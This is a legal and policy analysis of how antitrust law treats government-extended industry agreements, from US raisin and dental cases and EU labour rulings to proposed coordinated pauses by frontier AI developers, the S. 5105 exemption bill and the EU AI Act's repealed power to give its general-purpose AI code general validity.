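Extension makes the problem worse because it removes a cartel's main weakness, which is that outsiders can sell more when members sell less. Suppose five firms each sell 20 units, and four of them agree to sell only 15. If the fifth doubles its sales to 40, the market still receives 100 units, and the four have given up sales for nothing. If the government extends the agreement to the fifth firm, supply falls to 75 units and customers have no other supplier.

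Representativeness thresholds add to the concern, because the large share that helps to justify binding holdouts also gives the signatories power over the market. Antitrust agencies are most lenient towards collaborations with a small market share. US guidelines from 2000, since withdrawn, had a safety zone that generally ended at 20 per cent, and a law-and-economics group, ICLE, has proposed 25 per cent for joint research, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. A Dutch labour agreement normally needs at least 55 per cent before the minister will extend it.

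### California's raisin vote

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in Parker v. Brown (1943), which concerned a California raisin programme. The programme predated the federal raisin reserve that the Hornes refused to join. Under state law, ten growers could petition a commission to start a programme. A committee chosen mainly from growers' nominees drafted it, and the commission could approve or change the draft after a public hearing. The programme took effect if it had the consent of 65 per cent of the growers, owning at least 51 per cent of the acreage.

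Unlike a federal marketing order, the programme needed support by both measures, so neither a few large growers nor many small ones could normally have imposed it alone. For the 1940 crop, growers could sell only 30 per cent of their standard raisins freely and had to put the rest into pools that the committee controlled. Porter Brown, a raisin grower and packer, sued the state officials in charge.

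The Court assumed that the programme would have broken the Sherman Act if growers had set it up by private agreement. It still upheld the programme unanimously, because the Act targeted private conduct and contained no sign that Congress wanted to restrain the states. Growers had proposed and approved the programme, but California had created it by law and enforced it with penalties. As in Currin v. Wallace, the tobacco case, the Court treated the growers' vote as a condition the legislature had attached to its own rule.

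This reasoning became the doctrine of state action immunity. It did not depend on the size of the growers' majority, and the Court warned that a state cannot protect private firms merely by authorising them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. The Court also did not require that the people who paid for the programme have a say in it. More than 90 per cent of California's raisins were sold outside the state, to customers who could not vote in the referendum or for the legislature.

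### Permission and supervision

In California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum (1980), the Court ruled that private parties have this immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the parties do.

California required wine producers to file resale prices and prohibited wholesalers from selling below them. Midcal, a wholesaler, faced penalties for selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. The state's policy was clear enough, but the state enforced whatever prices the producers chose without checking whether they were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing and refused antitrust immunity.

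Officials' power to intervene doesn't protect an agreement from antitrust law unless they use it. In FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance (1992), insurers had jointly set fees that took effect unless state regulators objected within a fixed period. The Court held that the insurers had to show that officials had actually examined the fees. Antitrust law is stricter on this point than the nondelegation doctrine. In Consumers' Research, the telecoms case, it was enough that the agency could revise the private company's projections.

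North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some bodies that are formally part of the state. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the dentists who served on the board in those years also earned money from whitening teeth.

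The Court denied the board immunity by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates needs supervision just as a trade association does. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not take part in the market. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that North Carolina had created the board as a state agency, which should have settled the matter. He also thought courts would struggle to tell when market participants control a board.

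A US state that copied the Dutch practice of measuring support for an agreement and leaving its content to the parties would therefore give signatories little protection. French officials, who correct clauses but seldom refuse an agreement, come closer to active supervision. A US court would still want evidence that officials had considered the agreement's effects on competition as well as its legality.

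### Exemptions that Congress has written

State action immunity exists because Congress did not mean to override the states, so a federal department's approval does not confer it. Firms that rely on federal approval normally need an act of Congress to protect them. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because Congress had laid down a formal procedure under the industrial codes of 1933 and the companies had not used it.

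Farm law has an express exemption. Under section 608b of title 7 of the US Code, the Secretary of Agriculture may make marketing agreements with handlers, producers and others after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. These agreements do not violate the antitrust laws, and the statute sets no test of active supervision. The Secretary is a party to the agreement, unlike an official who later approves a private deal.

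In United States v. Borden (1939), milk distributors accused of fixing prices in Chicago argued that the farm statute had displaced the Sherman Act in their industry. The Court held that the statute protected only agreements made with the Secretary of Agriculture in the way it prescribed. Section 608b protects the participants in an agreement from antitrust law, while a separate section lets the Secretary bind handlers that refuse to sign. A law to extend industry agreements in another field would need both provisions, and Congress can enact either without the other.

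Labour law also has an antitrust exemption, which the Court limited in United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965). A small coal company alleged that the miners' union had agreed with large mines to impose high wages on small mines and drive them out of business. The Court held that a union could seek the same wages from every employer, but would lose its exemption if it agreed with one group of employers to impose those wages on others.

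The union and the large mines had also asked the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a government power producer. The Court considered these efforts lawful, even if they were meant to eliminate competition. Firms may therefore jointly ask a government to bind their rivals. They take a greater risk if they start restricting competition before the government has answered.

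### Pension funds, bakers and cognac

EU law reaches a similar result for labour agreements in a different way. Albany, a Dutch textile company, refused to pay into its industry's pension fund, which the labour minister had made compulsory at the request of employers and unions. Albany had its own pension scheme and argued that the compulsory fund restricted competition.

In Albany (1999), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that collective agreements inevitably restrict competition to some extent, but reasoned that the treaty's social aims would be seriously undermined if employers and workers could not jointly seek better conditions. Collectively bargained agreements intended to improve pay or working conditions therefore fall outside the cartel ban. Since the original agreement was lawful, the minister could extend it to other employers.

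The fund's monopoly needed a separate justification, because the fund was itself a business with the exclusive right to manage the industry's pensions. The Court found the monopoly justified because the fund had to accept every worker without a medical examination and charge a contribution that did not reflect individual risk. Without the monopoly, companies with young, healthy workers could have bought cheaper cover elsewhere, leaving the fund with the workers who cost more to insure.

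AG2R Prévoyance v. Beaudout (2011) went further, because the scheme allowed no exemptions. French bakers' associations and unions had chosen one insurer, AG2R, to provide extra health cover across the trade, and the minister had extended the agreement. Beaudout, a bakery with another insurer, refused to switch. The Court of Justice ruled that EU competition law did not prevent the extension, even to firms that already had equivalent cover. In 2013, however, France's constitutional court struck down the legal basis for imposing a single insurer on an industry, because this interfered too much with freedom of contract and enterprise.

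Trade agreements do not have the protection that Albany gives to labour agreements. In BNIC v. Clair (1985), the cognac trade association had agreed minimum prices between growers and merchants, and a French minister had extended the agreement. The association sued a merchant who had bought below the minimum. The Court of Justice held that the agreement was subject to the cartel ban despite the extension. France later used much the same device for the bakers, but Albany's exception depends on collective bargaining between employers and workers, not on a minister's decision to extend an agreement.

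A state also breaks EU law if it requires or encourages illegal cartels, reinforces their effects, or leaves decisions about economic regulation to private traders. In Reiff (1993), the Court of Justice accepted German road-haulage rates proposed by boards of industry experts, who by law had to consider the public interest and whose decisions the minister could replace. In API (2014), it rejected Italian minimum haulage costs that a body made up mainly of industry representatives had set without precise public-interest criteria. As in the dental case, it mattered who sat on the body and how much the public authorities really decided.

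### A joint pause in AI development

An agreement between frontier developers to limit risk would not qualify for the Albany exception, because it would not come from bargaining with workers over working conditions. Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, but only if they do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. An agreement among nearly all frontier developers might not meet that condition.

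The most restrictive proposal is a coordinated pause, in which developers would stop work on certain models until they had dealt with a danger. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines how US antitrust law would treat such a promise. Felstead starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers stop work on similar models until the failed one meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what binds the developers to pause.

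| Version | What developers commit to | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Little |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain; the rule of reason may apply |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable; possibly illegal per se |
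| Legal requirement | Nothing; the law orders the pause | None |

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that pauses alone does not break it, even if rivals later make the same choice. A contract to pause is an agreement, so Section 1 applies to it. The shared auditor avoids a direct contract between competitors, but one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work, which resembles a joint limit on output.

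Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. A firm commitment, a duty to notify competitors, verification and penalties for cheating would all help prove that an agreement existed. A voluntary pause avoids these problems but may achieve little, because a cautious developer would fall behind.

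Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had banned engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them, arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was beneficial, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous for their profession.

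The precedent does not settle the matter for AI, because the engineers had banned competitive bidding on all jobs, simple or risky, whereas a pause could depend on a particular model failing a particular test. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Courts also sometimes avoid applying the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument is plausible for an agreement that prevents a disaster, but a company would have to make it in court after a pause in which no disaster had occurred.

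The risks of an antitrust suit could deter a company from joining a pause that a court would eventually have allowed. Felstead mentions years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, whom federal officials cannot stop from suing.

A statute that ordered developers to stop at a specified danger level would remove most of the difficulty, because companies do not conspire with each other by obeying the same law. Felstead considers such a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. Extension would be only partly safe because it combines a mandate with an agreement. Once a valid federal order took effect, signatories and holdouts would both be complying with the law, but if the signatories had begun to pause earlier, they would have done so under a private agreement. Without an exemption, a more cautious design would make the text a joint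 proposal with no effect until the government adopted it, which is closer to the lobbying that the Court allowed in Pennington.

California could try to protect a pause through state action immunity, as it did when it regulated almost the whole national raisin crop. State officials would themselves have to review the test thresholds and know enough about the technology to disagree with the developers. A panel of the developers' own experts would have the same problem as the dental board.

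### Guidance from the agencies and a bill in Congress

The Justice Department and the FTC, which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect work on AI safety. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) proposed a safe harbour for collaboration on AI safety and cybersecurity. It also quoted with approval a former FTC lawyer's view that safe harbours should exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". Such an exclusion could leave a pausing agreement unprotected unless the agencies accepted that it served a legitimate joint purpose.

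A law on joint research protects registered ventures from the per se rule and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, according to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to permit temporary, reviewable limits tied to specific dangers. A 2015 act exempts sharing information about cyber threats, which covers some AI security work but not a decision to delay a model.

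On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105; U.S. Senate, 2026). Members of both parties backed it in the House. A similar text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June as a proposed amendment, covered joint strategies for "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training or release of AI.

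Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains how the bill would work. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and theft of a model's capabilities by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could share information about these risks, help each other address them and coordinate delays. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse. The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal and support the bill, so it is not a neutral assessment of the safeguards.

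The bill resembles section 608b and gives no power to bind outsiders. If three developers agreed to delay their next models, a fourth could still release its own. The bill therefore needs no representativeness threshold and raises no problem of private lawmaking. But the government would have a smaller role than in a farm marketing agreement, because companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay but would not need its approval. A state arrangement based only on notice would fail the Midcal test, but Congress can set a weaker condition because it is creating an exception to its own statute.

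Supporters say agency guidance alone would not be enough because it cannot stop private or state lawsuits. They point to cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in April 2014 and Congress still passed the exemption in December 2015. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. But OpenAI said in September that it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The difference may be that those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown.

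### The fear of a safety cartel

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. He said they were asking for barriers to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver.

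Ferguson's concern applies even more to extension than to S. 5105, because extension would both exempt the leading developers and bind their rivals. Suppose the leaders set a safety test that costs $20 million per model. The test would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $40 million one. It might still be justified, since a cheap model can be dangerous. Officials would have to judge that for themselves, because the companies proposing the test would gain from their rivals' higher costs.

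A joint standard can also be too low. Carmakers that had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI developers could likewise agree to run only a modest set of tests so that none of them has to spend more. An extended safety agreement would carry less of this risk if it set only minimum requirements and left every developer free to exceed them.

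Some officials doubt that an exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said in mid-September that none had asked. The department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. An update would help developers exchange technical warnings, but it would not necessarily cover the timing of releases, where they have most reason to fear a lawsuit.

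Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. S. 5105 had gone to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, and its supporters also tried to add the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Reports on that attempt differ. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had been added to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, described a narrow exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

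Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats had won control of both chambers from January 2027. If the exemption does not become law before the new Congress meets, S. 5105 will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

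## The EU's repealed power to give the general-purpose AI code general validity

From August 2024 to July 2026, the EU's AI Act let the European Commission approve a code of practice for AI developers and give it "a general validity within the Union". This power resembled a labour minister's power to extend a collective agreement, but was probably weaker. The Commission appears never to have used it before EU legislators removed it.

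The code covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The Act itself imposes duties on every company that offers such a model in the EU. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

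These duties are broadly worded, and the GPAI Code, published on 10 July 2025, describes in more detail how a developer can fulfil them. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) calls the code non-binding and notes that companies may use different technical means to meet the same obligations.

A developer that stays out of the code is therefore still bound by Articles 53 and 55, whereas a Dutch haulier outside the collective agreement has no duties under it until the minister extends it. General validity could at most have prescribed how the developer met its duties under those articles.

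### A committee of governments in place of a threshold

RGPD's *Codes of practice* still has the original wording of Article 56(6). Under that wording, the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI department, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether a code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. The Commission could then approve the code and give it general validity through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply an EU law.

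The article set no representativeness threshold. The AI Office could invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draft and sign a code, but the Commission could in principle have approved one that only a single developer had signed. According to EPRS, the Commission chose independent experts to write the GPAI Code. Developers did not negotiate it with one another as employers and unions negotiate a pay agreement.

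For approval, the Commission instead had to put its draft decision to a committee of officials from the 27 member states. Under the EU's general rules for such committees, the Commission must adopt a draft if a qualified majority supports it, meaning at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it, but can amend it or take it to an appeal committee.

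When neither side has a qualified majority, the Commission may usually adopt the draft, but not if most of the states oppose it or if it concerns the protection of human health or safety. An act approving rules for dangerous AI models might well have fallen under the health and safety exception. In that case, four states with more than 35 per cent of the population could have held it up by withholding their votes.

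Germany also makes extension depend on a committee, but its members come from employers' associations and unions. The EU committee had no seats for developers or their workers. Its vote could show government support for a code, which is closer to the consent behind ordinary legislation than to industry consent.

### Two readings of "general validity"

Suppose developer A has signed the code, developer B has not, and the Commission then gives the code general validity. If that made the code binding on everyone, B would have to carry out every commitment in it, as Geotech Kancev had to pay into the German building fund. If it only confirmed that developers could rely on the code throughout the EU, B could still choose its own methods, and the decision would mainly help A, which could be more confident that following the code would count as evidence of compliance.

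The binding reading has some support. An implementing act is legally binding, and the AI Act's preamble presents approval of a code as an alternative to "common rules" written by the Commission, which would bind every developer. A vote of 27 governments also seems an elaborate procedure if companies could ignore the code once it was approved.

But Articles 53(4) and 55(2) are hard to reconcile with that reading. They let a developer rely on a code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that neither adheres to an "approved code of practice" nor complies with such a standard must show other adequate means of compliance. Article 56(6) also used "approve" for the Commission's decision, so the legislators expected some developers to stay outside even an approved code. If approval had made the code compulsory,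 the rule on other adequate means would have had little purpose.

Other descriptions of the power mostly fit the reliance reading. A Portuguese government web page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, says that general validity serves "to demonstrate compliance". The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a compliance guide, treats the use of an approved code as optional for providers. Neither has legal authority, but they show that the reliance reading was more than a technical argument for firms that did not sign.

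EU law would also have limited what a binding approval could impose. An implementing act can add detail to a law but not new obligations. If the code went beyond what Articles 53 and 55 required, the Commission could not have imposed the extra requirements on B by approving the code.

Under the reliance reading, general validity seems to have added little to the adequacy assessment. In its guidance on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission explains that the assessment establishes whether companies can rely on that code to show compliance, and mentions general validity only as a further possibility. A national court might have given a formal act more weight than a published assessment, but the AI Act does not explain what the extra approval was for.

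### The same words in data protection law

The phrase appeared earlier in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, where its purpose is clearer. An industry association can draft a code of conduct on how its members handle personal data, and a national data protection authority can approve it. If the code concerns activities in several member states, the board of national authorities must first give an opinion. The Commission may then decide under Article 40(9), after a committee vote of the same kind, that the approved code has general validity within the Union.

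General validity thus gives EU-wide standing to a code that one country's authority has approved. It does not appear to bind companies that do not sign. The GDPR requires each code to provide for monitoring of the companies that "undertake to apply it", and makes no exception for codes with general validity. It also lets companies that are not subject to the regulation sign a code with general validity to receive personal data from Europe, but they must make their own binding commitments because the Commission's decision does not create them.

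If the AI Act used the phrase in the same sense, the reliance reading is correct. That would also explain why the power had so little function. National authorities enforce the GDPR, so a single decision that covers all of them is useful. But the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so there were no differing national approvals to unify. The legislators may have reused the GDPR's wording without considering what it would add.

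The Commission appears never to have used either power. National regulators in Belgium and France approved two EU-wide codes for cloud services in 2021, but those approvals were not Commission decisions under Article 40(9). The GPAI Code has only an adequacy assessment. The reliance reading is more convincing, but it is not settled, because no court seems to have interpreted general validity in either law.

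### How the legislators removed the power

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting its power to give the code general validity, as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gave only the general reason that the EU should set harmonised conditions for applying a law only where strictly necessary. It did not explain why general validity failed that test. The Commission called the package technical and carried out no impact assessment.

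The draft also contained a mistake. According to the explanatory memorandum, the proposal would end the power, but the proposed amendment replaced only the first part of Article 56(6). The power was in the second part, so the amendment, read literally, would have left it in place.

By March 2026 the member states' negotiators had corrected this. A compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced the whole paragraph and gave a more specific reason. According to the new text, codes of practice do not need approval by an implementing act because they have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, do not create a presumption of conformity.

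A presumption of conformity means the regulator must assume a company complies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies that follow a harmonised standard get this presumption for the duties the standard covers, whereas following a code only gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance.

The same reasoning appears in the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). From 27 July 2026, its Article 1(21) replaced Article 56(6) with a version that omits the sentences on general validity. A parallel change removed the Commission's power to approve codes for labelling AI-generated content.

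The stated reason for the repeal, that the codes had limited effect, makes most sense if general validity never bound firms that had not signed. A power to make a voluntary code compulsory for a whole industry would have had a large legal effect, and legislators who thought they were giving it up are unlikely to have called the codes' effect limited. This argument is somewhat circular, though, since the GPAI Code's effect may have been limited partly because the Commission had never approved it.

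The new paragraph also made the Commission solely responsible for assessing a code, which the AI Office and the Board used to do together. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states therefore lost their committee vote on approval and their equal part in the assessment, though their own negotiators had agreed to both changes by March.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer provides for approval. The legislators addressed this in the preamble, writing that developers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. But the preamble cites Article 54(2), which concerns developers' representatives in the EU, apparently in error for Article 55(2). The purpose is clear, so neither problem is likely to trouble a signatory, but it would have been more careful to amend the two articles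 themselves.

### The remaining power to write common rules

The GPAI Code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out more than two months late. Under Article 56(9), the Commission could adopt common rules for fulfilling the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The same committee of member states would vote on those rules.

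The Commission and the Board found the GPAI Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, so neither condition was met. The power to write common rules still exists, because the 2026 regulation left Article 56(9) unchanged. The Commission must keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives, and the inadequacy condition has no clear deadline. If the code became outdated as models grew more capable, the Commission could arguably declare it inadequate and write common rules.

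Common rules would bind developers that had not signed the code, as an extended labour agreement binds firms that did not sign it. Extension depends on wide support for an agreement, but under Article 56(9) the Commission can impose common rules only if the voluntary code fails. If every developer but one had signed the code, the Commission could not impose common rules on the last one as long as the code remained adequate.

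This arrangement gives developers a reason to help produce a workable code, because the alternative may be rules they like less. It does little to protect signatories from a competitor that does not sign and spends less on safety. Signatories can only ask the Commission to enforce the Act's general duties against that competitor.

The options now open to a developer, and the rules it might one day have to follow, have different legal effects.

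| Basis for compliance | Is it compulsory? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code assessed as adequate | No | The developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard, once published | No | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| The developer's own measures | Only if it uses neither of the above | The Commission assesses whether they are adequate |
| Common rules under Article 56(9), if adopted | Yes | They bind every developer in scope |

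### What a developer that has not signed must do

Developer B, which has not signed, must first work out which duties apply to its model. If training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and B must notify the Commission within two weeks. B must then comply with Article 55 as well as Article 53. Some details are the same whether or not a developer has signed the code, such as the AI Office's mandatory template for the summary of training data.

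B must also show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission says it expects developers outside the code to report their measures and explain how these meet the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. It also warns that these developers may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

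Suppose the code calls for outside experts to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and B uses a separate team of its own employees instead. In a gap analysis, B would describe the difference and give evidence that its team is independent and skilled enough to find the same dangers. It might have the team test an older model whose weaknesses outside experts had already identified. The Commission could accept the analysis, ask for more information or have its own experts evaluate the model. If an evaluation raised serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission could require B to reduce the risk. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

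B would not break the law just by departing from the code. To fine it, the Commission would have to find that B had breached the Act, for example because its testing was too weak for Article 55. By contrast, a Dutch haulier under an extended agreement commits a breach by paying less than the agreed wage, however well it otherwise treats its drivers. The Act does require B to demonstrate adequate means of compliance, so B could be in breach even with excellent safeguards if it refused to explain them.

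The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, six days after the repeal took effect. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can be a much larger share of a small developer's turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The Commission can also fine providers for withholding requested information or refusing access to a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

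The Commission promised developers that sign the code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than others would have, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments a developer has made under a code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the final code left key questions unanswered. A developer that wants to comply by other methods cannot be sure in advance which ones the Commission will accept.

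This puts some pressure on holdouts such as Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but much less than the tax that pushed American coal companies into the code of 1935. Developers have the same duties whether or not they sign the GPAI Code, but those that don't sign must explain more and the AI Office examines them more closely. For a large company with its own safety and legal staff, the extra work may be modest. A smaller developer may find it easier to sign than to prove that its own approach works just as well.

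How voluntary the code remains will depend on how the Commission handles gap analyses. If it accepts different methods that achieve the same result, B has a real choice. If it treats every departure from the code as a defect to correct, B will end up following most of the code without any vote by the member states.

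## Counting consent among a handful of frontier AI developers

The EU could have given the GPAI Code general validity regardless of how much of the industry had signed it. A law modelled on Dutch or old German extension rules would require measuring that share, which is awkward in frontier AI because so few companies train the most capable models. One signature can change the share by ten percentage points or more, and so can a decision about which companies belong to the industry.

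### Who has signed what

AI developers have signed several voluntary texts since 2024, none of which binds a company that did not sign. The table covers eight large developers, all American except Mistral, which is French.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | GPAI Code, safety chapter, 2025 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
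| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, this chapter only | Yes | No |
| Share of the eight | 100% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four more had joined by December 2025. Only 12 companies had published a policy by then, including all of the eight except Mistral, so a count of signatures overstated how many companies had kept their promise.

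Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the GPAI Code, Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September there were 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page it keeps up to date. Eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined. No large Chinese developer was on it. Meta had refused to sign because it thought the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025).

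The White House accord is 308 words long. It asks developers for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The signatories were the five in the table and the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. There were still six signatories in late October, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

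This accord comes closest to a text that a government might one day extend, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and the document mentions that its measures could later become law. For now it sets no penalties and no timeline. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft. That would make Meta, which rejected the European code, the main author of the American accord.

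The newest text, the Paris Call, commits governments, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Six countries and ten companies signed, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the call contains no shared risk limits. It remains open to new endorsements, so the last column may change.

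Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts. Meta and Microsoft took opposite sides on each of the last three. A developer's consent to one safety text is therefore a poor guide to whether it will accept the next, and a government would have to count support separately for each agreement. It might also have to count by chapter. Only six of the eight developers support the GPAI Code's copyright chapter, because xAI did not sign it.

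Outsiders cannot check the terms of another arrangement, a voluntary framework that several leading companies agreed to in August 2026. Under the framework, the US government may review models before release, but the administration decided not to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

### When 50, 55 and 60 per cent are the same rule

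If every firm has the same weight, the number of signatures needed is the threshold multiplied by the number of firms, rounded up. With five firms and a 55 per cent threshold, the result is 2.75, so three must sign.

| Equal firms | At least 50% | At least 55% | At least 60% | At least two-thirds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 13 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
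| 100 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 67 |

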